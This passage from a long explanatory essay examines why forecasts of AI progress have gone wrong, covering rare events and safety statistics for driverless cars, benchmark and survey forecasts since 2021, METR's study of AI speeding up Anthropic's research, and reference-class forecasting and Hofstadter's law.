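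If the cars meet one odd situation per 1,000 miles, a new kind turns up about every 8,300 miles (1,000 ÷ 0.12). Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a new kind about every eight months. A fleet as busy as Waymo's in California, which covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, would meet more than 40 a day.

The chance of meeting a new kind of situation falls as the log grows, but it may fall slowly. Suppose the company logs another 10,000 situations. Some of the 1,200 kinds that had appeared once turn up again, while new kinds appear for the first time, so that 1,800 kinds have now appeared exactly once. The chance that the next situation is new is then 1,800 ÷ 20,000, or 9%. Doubling the log has reduced the chance by only a quarter, from 12%. An engineer who saw rapid early progress, when the software was learning common situations from each week's driving, could easily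 have expected the rest to go as fast.

The estimate assumes that future events are independent and come from the same mix as past ones. Logs from dry streets in Phoenix are a poor guide to floods in Atlanta, and logs from city streets are a poor guide to freeways, so a company's records become less useful when it expands. A single storm can also flood fifty roads, and those floods should count as one event because they share a cause.

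The answer depends on how the engineers sort the log. If they file every closure under "roadworks", few kinds of situation will appear only once, and the log will seem to cover nearly everything. If they separate closed ramps from closed lanes, and night from day, many more kinds will appear only once in the same log. The log also omits any situation that nobody recognized as odd.

Finally, the estimate doesn't measure severity. A mattress in the road and a flooded underpass each count as one new kind of situation, whether the car handles it well, stops and requests help, or kills someone. As with the fat-tailed overruns of large projects, a few surprises can cause most of the harm, and an engineer can't tell from the 12% how many will be that serious.

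### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

A developer could ignore the list of situations and count deaths instead. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

American traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of a death in any one mile would be F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. Kalra and Paddock wanted 95% confidence, so they looked for the distance at which such a car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

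(1 − F)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would average three deaths over about 275 million miles, and would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without any. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure assumes no deaths. With one death, by the same reasoning, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release.

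Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to 275 million, but there have been deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another vehicle struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes regardless of fault. That rate covers every type of road in the country, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

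Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so injury rates can show much sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. About four million miles without an injury would show a lower rate than people's. Waymo has driven so far that its lead on injuries can't plausibly be luck, but Tesla hasn't. In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the rate Waymo estimates for Austin, average drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and about 29% of the time they would have none. Tesla's record is therefore weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, even if "notable" includes every injury.

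Kalra and Paddock's calculation has the same weakness as the Good–Turing estimate. In a message that Jones quoted on a mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. But developers update the software constantly. Strictly, they should start counting again after each update, although miles driven with a similar earlier version surely provide some evidence.

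The difficulty of proving that driverless cars were safe was foreseeable, not an unknown unknown. In 2015, anyone could have used the national death rate to calculate that a company would need either decades of testing or some other way to show that its cars were safe. In practice, the companies released a few cars in easy places and expanded from there, so reaching a million cars this way takes a long time.

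### Regulation, cost and the safety bar

Tesla missed its target date for a self-driving trip from Los Angeles to New York, evidently because the software wasn't good enough. Tesla executives have given regulation as a reason for expanding one city at a time, but regulation can't explain why the company missed that date. The trip needed only one car, and because a driver would be in the seat ready to take over, no regulator had to approve a driverless service first.

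Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told analysts in October 2026 that the main obstacles were still technological and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). His statement is fairly good evidence that the technology was still holding Tesla back, because a company that has missed its dates would usually rather blame the government. Regulators have more influence on where cars appear. California demands more than Texas, and federal rules are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, which the Cybercab doesn't have. California's freeway ban also delayed Waymo, but only after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks.

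Cost has limited how many driverless cars are on the road more than what they can do. When Ford gave up on Argo AI, it said profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Waymo's costs are still a problem even where its cars drive well. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before, and empty cars also needed help from remote staff. A company with unlimited money could have put more cars on the road, but they would still have driven into closed lanes.

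It is harder to judge how much the required level of safety delayed driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presents the argument that cars released early may improve faster and save more lives in the end, and the counterargument that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. In October 2023, a General Motors robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the robotaxi permits, and fourteen months later General Motors stopped funding the service.

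Regulators ask for more than an average driver's safety record. Waymo's injury rate on city streets is far below the average driver's, and the roadworks incidents that led to the November ban caused no injuries or collisions. Regulators have good reason to be stricter with software, because thousands of Waymo's cars run the same program and can make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May, while a careless driver who enters a closed lane is a danger only on that trip. The high bar has probably delayed Waymo, especially on freeways, where its published comparison with human drivers doesn't apply. It can't explain why companies missed the promises they made from 2016 to 2019, since they were nowhere near offering thousands of cars.

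Optimism and salesmanship also shaped the predicted dates. Investors value Tesla largely on the promise of robotaxis and robots, so Musk had a reason to name an early year whether or not he believed it.

### How far does the comparison with general AI go?

General AI may meet a similar obstacle. Most office jobs, like most journeys, consist largely of familiar cases with an occasional strange one, and an AI system that has handled thousands of familiar cases may still fail on a strange one. For much the same reason, high test scores don't guarantee good results in real work. If the definition of general AI requires a system to be as dependable as a person in unusual situations, the last few per cent of cases could take much longer to solve than the rest, as Bar-Hillel expected of machine translation.

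But a car has to respond within a second or two, and a mistake can kill someone. Most intellectual work allows more time and more checking. The bookkeeper who is moving her firm's accounts to new software can set a puzzling invoice aside for later. A program trying to prove a theorem can make many attempts, and a proof-checker will reject the bad ones. Rare cases should therefore delay useful AI less in these kinds of work than they delayed driverless cars, though they would matter just as much in surgery or in running a power station.

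Most of the promises about cars also concerned large commercial services, which need permission, factories and customers, whereas general AI arrives, by the definition used here, when one system exists that can do the work. The fairest comparison is therefore with Waymo's first public driverless rides in 2020, and the delay was short by that standard. The forecasts of 2015 are already more than six years late if the standard is a car that can drive anywhere a person can.

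General AI has to do far more than drive, so there are more places where an unforeseen obstacle could appear. But broad knowledge may also help with rare events. A person who has never driven through a flood can still decide to turn round, because they know that water can be deep and that engines stop in it. A system that had learned the same things from text and pictures might cope with situations that were missing from its driving records.

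Driverless cars are also a single case, and people usually choose them as the comparison because they were late. Over the same years, language models improved faster than many forecasters expected. Anyone who had used only driverless cars as a reference class for AI in 2021 would have corrected for too much optimism rather than too little.

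## Why have many recent forecasts of AI been too slow?

Since 2021, AI systems have usually reached test scores earlier than forecasters expected, sometimes by years. Many forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower pace, and many misunderstood how test scores rise. They also could not account for methods that nobody had yet invented or shown to work. Forecasts about robots, jobs and ordinary work have not been too slow in the same way, and some have been too fast.

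### A mathematics test in 2021

In summer 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One benchmark, MATH, consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best program at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters' median forecast for the best score was 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt thought even that pace was surprisingly fast.

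At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved 50.3% of the problems. The forecasters had expected that much progress to take nearly four years, and it took less than one. Google had trained the model on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, got it to write out its working, and took whichever answer it gave most often over many attempts. The best-known paper on getting language models to write out their working came out in January 2022, after the forecasters had answered, and for them the technique was an unknown unknown that sped up progress.

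Steinhardt checked three other benchmarks that June. Scores on an exam covering 57 subjects reached 67.5%, also above the forecast of 57.1%, and scores on a video test were slightly above the forecast. On a test of whether programs can recognise images altered to fool them, the best score was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. It repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different people. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with what AI could do by 2023.

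The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. AI reached six milestones before their median dates and missed the dates for another six. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not mastered even though they had been 90% sure it would by then.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Asking when something will happen if it already has may have confused respondents. But ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

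Those five misses are closer to one miss than to five, because a single program, ChatGPT, caused them all. They show that the researchers didn't expect it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often researchers are wrong in general.

Alexander suspects that these researchers, like the forecasters of general AI whom Muehlhauser described, picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who always allows six years for a task that sounds moderately hard will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if people had fixed dates in mind and moved six years if they had fixed waits in mind, so the answers were about halfway between the two.

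AI Impacts also asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Separately, after questions about particular jobs, it asked when machines could meet the same standard in every occupation.

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference, since the median answers to the two questions in 2023 were 69 years apart even though the questions mean nearly the same thing.

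Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to people with good records, have also moved both earlier and later. The harder of its two main questions about general AI, as Alexander describes it, is about a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass a programming interview and assemble a Lego set. In 2020 the site's users put this roughly fifty years away. By December 2024 their median was about 2031, but by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, even though AI progress had outpaced many other forecasts in the meantime. The Lego set may be part of the reason, since a better language model does little to speed up a robot's hands.

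Metaculus users have predicted AI developments better than a simple formula based on how often things happened in the past. But their advantage was about 30% smaller on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI than on all 1,373 questions that Alexander cites. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

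FrontierMath is a benchmark of math problems that take experts hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes at a given success rate. The time horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

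| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
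| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the panel expected less progress than Todd on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so their errors were larger than his. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

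Other sources broadly support these outcomes. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% at the start of 2025 and about 25% that October, which is consistent with 40% by the end of the year. But the 94% score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

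Not every forecast in Todd's article was too low. His forecast that leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054.

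In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is right, the median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd says that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. The institute's rules require it to wait at least two years after publication before considering a prize. If mathematicians find an error that nobody can repair, the forecast could still turn out right.

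Todd is less cautious about the hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI announced in October. He writes that AI had solved them, but the headline of the *Economist* article he links to calls this a claim by OpenAI. The company has published many of the proofs in a form a computer can check, and has said the others could contain errors.

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Even if only some of OpenAI's proofs hold up, most forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

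### Old trends and logarithmic scales

Todd blames his early errors mainly on the trend he chose. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 27 minutes at 80% success. A year of growth at the old pace would raise that to 81 minutes, and a year at the new pace to four and a half hours. The panel's typical forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, which is between the two.

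It is often reasonable to expect a burst of progress to fade, especially when there is a specific reason it should. The same post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027 because developers were rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share could not keep growing so fast once it was large. The argument may still turn out to be right in 2027, but it was based on a limit the forecaster could see, and other improvements could make up for that limit.

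Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. This can't be exactly right for high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. A better rule uses the odds, the number of problems solved for each one not solved.

Suppose a program solves 2% of the problems on a benchmark, and its odds of solving a given problem double every three months. After three months it solves about 4%. One forecaster expects it to keep gaining 2 percentage points every three months, while another expects the odds to keep doubling.

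| Months from the start | Adding 2 points each time | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |
| 12 | 10% | 25% |
| 18 | 14% | 57% |
| 24 | 18% | 84% |

The two forecasts barely differ for the first six months, so the first forecaster has no early warning of the mistake. Scores also level off near 100%, which can make a program seem to have stopped improving when the test just has no harder questions left.

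Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster than this rule implies. They went from 10% to 40% during 2025, which multiplied the odds by six. At that rate, they would have reached about 72% by September 2026, but they reached 94%. Epoch's corrections may explain some of the difference, but progress probably sped up as well.

AI progress sped up partly because of new training methods. When Bengio and colleagues published a review of AI in January 2025, developers had only recently introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. By October, every major developer was training its models this way. Bengio and colleagues say the resulting gains came largely without bigger training runs. A forecaster who projected AI progress only from the size of training runs would have missed them, just as Steinhardt's forecasters missed the methods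 behind Minerva. The gains from more reinforcement learning also fit Sutton's argument for general methods that use growing computing power.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published unusually detailed accounts of how its views have changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The authors thought this course of events was the most likely, but their median dates were later. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for general AI was 2028.

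| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | General AI | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| November 2025 | General AI | Kokotajlo: around 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The group defines a superhuman AI researcher roughly as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. That isn't quite general AI, so the four forecasts are not exactly comparable, but the direction of each change is clear.

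In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted the full automation of programming about three years later than its old model had. The group had come to expect that AI would speed up research less before automating it completely. Events in 2026 then seemed to point to earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both this forecast and the one for 2027 in the table assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

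Their biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

### METR's study of Anthropic

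In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, where they examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

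The main evidence that METR could publish is an index, modelled on one by Epoch AI, that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress matched that "between October 2023 and October 2025".

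The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. One possible reason for the gap is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's later progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

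METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about 0.7, which is one way to arrive at Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7. The result is much less surprising at the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

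Outsiders can't check which figure is right. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's researchers also disagreed with each other about how to interpret what they saw.

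METR took no payment for the study, and the published data show faster progress, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's announcement. But the data are benchmark scores, and METR itself warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, for instance if further automation speeds up research again.

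Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Forecasters who use only public models therefore have old information, and their forecasts will be too slow whenever progress speeds up.

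### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If the growth of computing power stays the same, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If computing power was responsible for a third of the old progress, the contribution from better methods must rise from two thirds of the old total to five thirds, which is 2.5 times as much. If computing power was responsible for half, that contribution must triple. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

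Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need computing power of their own. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, a common formula in economics makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments didn't increase, researchers would have to get four times as much done to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as much to triple it. Discoveries also become harder once researchers have made the easy ones, so Cotra raises her guess to about ten times.

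In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which appears to closely match Cotra's calculation. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration.

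The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding because METR's confident statement covers only the computing power used for training, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. If Anthropic bought much of the extra progress this way, its researchers may be far less than ten times as fast.

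### Tasks of a few minutes

Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at real tasks inside the company, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. It updated the data in November, and Google published similar figures for a single period. Naam calculated that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

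Todd and others estimate the newest models' time horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. Among the models METR has tested, each increase of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Naam found that this method overestimated time horizons by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the particular problem, while the people at OpenAI and Google know their own systems well. METR has estimated that an expert who knows the problem well may be up to ten times as fast. Even after the full tenfold correction, estimates from the index would still be three or four times too high.

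A constant gap would delay AI's progress at real work but not slow it down. A gap of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half if time horizons grow tenfold a year. But Naam says the gap is widening, because the time horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is his most important evidence, but it covers only a few months. It may also understate progress, because people tend to give AI harder tasks as it improves, so the 16-minute tasks of October may have been harder than those of June.

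METR's estimate and Naam's could both be right. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant can save time even if it often fails. Suppose AI does half of all one-hour tasks correctly, and a researcher needs five minutes to check each result and an hour to redo each failure. Each task then takes the researcher an average of 35 minutes instead of 60. If checking takes half an hour, the average is 60 minutes and the AI saves no time. The speed-up therefore depends as much on how easy the work is to check as on how long a task AI can finish by itself.

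### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR has also shown that people can be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source software that they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

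The trial was small, and programmers who know a large project well may get less help from AI than most. But people who had just done the work were wrong even about the direction of the effect. This is good reason to discount the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, though it doesn't show that they gained nothing.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the results for both groups were also compatible with AI making them slightly slower. Some programmers refused to do tasks without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than it measured. A forecaster who relied on the first trial alone would have expected too little from 2026's tools.

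### Test scores and real work

Someone who treats success on a benchmark as success at real jobs will expect general AI too soon. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are clear and easy to grade, and developers sometimes tune their models to those tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's first study of time horizons, from early 2025, provides little evidence about when AI could replace most workers.

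Assuming that AI can do a job once it passes the corresponding test makes forecasts too early, which can hide the errors that make them too slow. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass a test in six years and to be able to do the corresponding job then. AI passes the test after two years but takes four more to become dependable at the job. The job forecast is right only because the two errors cancelled out. If the forecaster then halves every estimate because AI passed the test sooner than expected, the next job forecast will be too early.

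*AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. By Naam's calculation, it also overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could do by more than a hundredfold, so customers are evidently paying a lot for systems that they still have to check every few minutes.

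## How can a forecast allow for what it does not list?

A forecaster can leave room for unknown unknowns even though nobody can list them. Forecasters have tried correcting an estimate against past projects, multiplying it, allowing for the chance that their model is wrong, counting the years people have already tried and failed, and setting aside time or probability under a heading such as "other". Each method needs at least one number that the forecaster must guess or take from past cases. For general AI, that number often affects the forecast more than the rest of the calculation does.

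### Reference-class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studied the overruns on IT projects, turned the outside view into a routine for planners called reference-class forecasting. The planner picks finished projects similar to the new one, works out how far each went over its estimate, and ranks the overruns by size. She then raises her own estimate enough to cover whatever share of those overruns she chooses.

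In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for Britain's Department for Transport. For railways, they recommended adding 40% to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. A planner with an estimate of £100 million would budget £140 million or £157 million. These percentages come from past overruns, which include the cost of whatever surprised the earlier planners.

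A railway planner can use other railways. Someone forecasting general AI has several possible classes, and they point in different directions.

| Reference class | What happened | Effect on a forecast of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's and Good's predictions of the 1960s | Every date passed without general AI | Later |
| Promises about driverless cars | Services came late and stayed small | Later |
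| Large engineering projects | Most overran, a few of them enormously | Later, with a long tail |
| Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 | Most were too slow | Earlier |

A forecaster could defend any of these classes. The forecasts of test scores are the most recent and concern the same technology, but AI has often passed a test years before it could do the corresponding job. The engineering projects supply thousands of cases, but their builders knew that a bridge or a refinery was possible with the methods they had. The choice of class determines both the direction and the size of the correction, so two people can both follow Flyvbjerg's routine and end up with forecasts that differ more than their original ones did.

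Some forecasters have used the human brain as their comparison. The roboticist Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked this kind of reasoning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a series of imagined conversations. One character insists that a humble forecaster should treat Moravec's figure as a base rate. Yudkowsky answers that one thing gives a base rate for another only if the two are similar enough, and that evolution producing a brain is too unlike people designing a program. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

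The watts example shows that a forecast based on a quantity AI shares with the brain also needs some reason to think that quantity is holding AI back. There is much more reason to think this of computing power than of electricity, since AI systems have improved for decades as developers used more computing power. But that evidence comes from the history of AI, and it doesn't establish how much computing power will be enough.

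### Hofstadter's law

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed Hofstadter's law, that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. He was writing about chess, where people had once predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and ten years later that still seemed more than ten years off. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 18 years after the book came out.

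In practice, people apply the law by multiplying. Someone who expects a job to take ten years doubles the estimate to twenty. Taken literally, the law would then require raising the twenty to forty, the forty to eighty, and so on without end. It also doesn't specify a factor, so the forecaster has to get one from somewhere else. Buehler's thesis writers took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, so a student might multiply by 1.64, but then she is using a reference class and keeping only its average.

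In *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated whether to multiply at all. At the time, Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. They were forecasting when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that can be done remotely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Cotra said Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law. She found his scenario plausible but gave it, or anything faster, a 25% chance, half the chance he gave it. Erdil thought the same complaint applied to Cotra's forecast. Kokotajlo suggested that the other two were multiplying their forecasts to allow for the law, whereas he would "add three years". One of them agreed with that description and said that adding a fixed amount seemed a bad way to lengthen any forecast without a strong reason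 specific to the subject.

| Estimate before correction | Add three years | Double it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 30 years | 33 years | 60 years |

Kokotajlo thought Hofstadter's law was really the planning fallacy, and that it applies only to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to those made by extending a trend. Nobody, he said, looks at a graph of the falling price of solar power and halves its slope because things take longer than expected. In his view, the scenarios in which general AI comes soon are mostly lists of steps, and the ones in which it comes late are mostly trends, so only the early ones need correcting. He could easily imagine general AI in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and said 2027, but he rejected adding something like 15 years.

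The evidence in earlier sections partly supports him. The students who underestimated how long their essays would take were thinking about steps, and forecasters who extended trends in test scores since 2021 have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. But a trend in computing power or test scores can only be used to predict general AI if somebody decides what level is high enough, and that judgment can leave things out just as a plan can. One of Kokotajlo's opponents admitted to being repeatedly wrong since 2020 about how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value.

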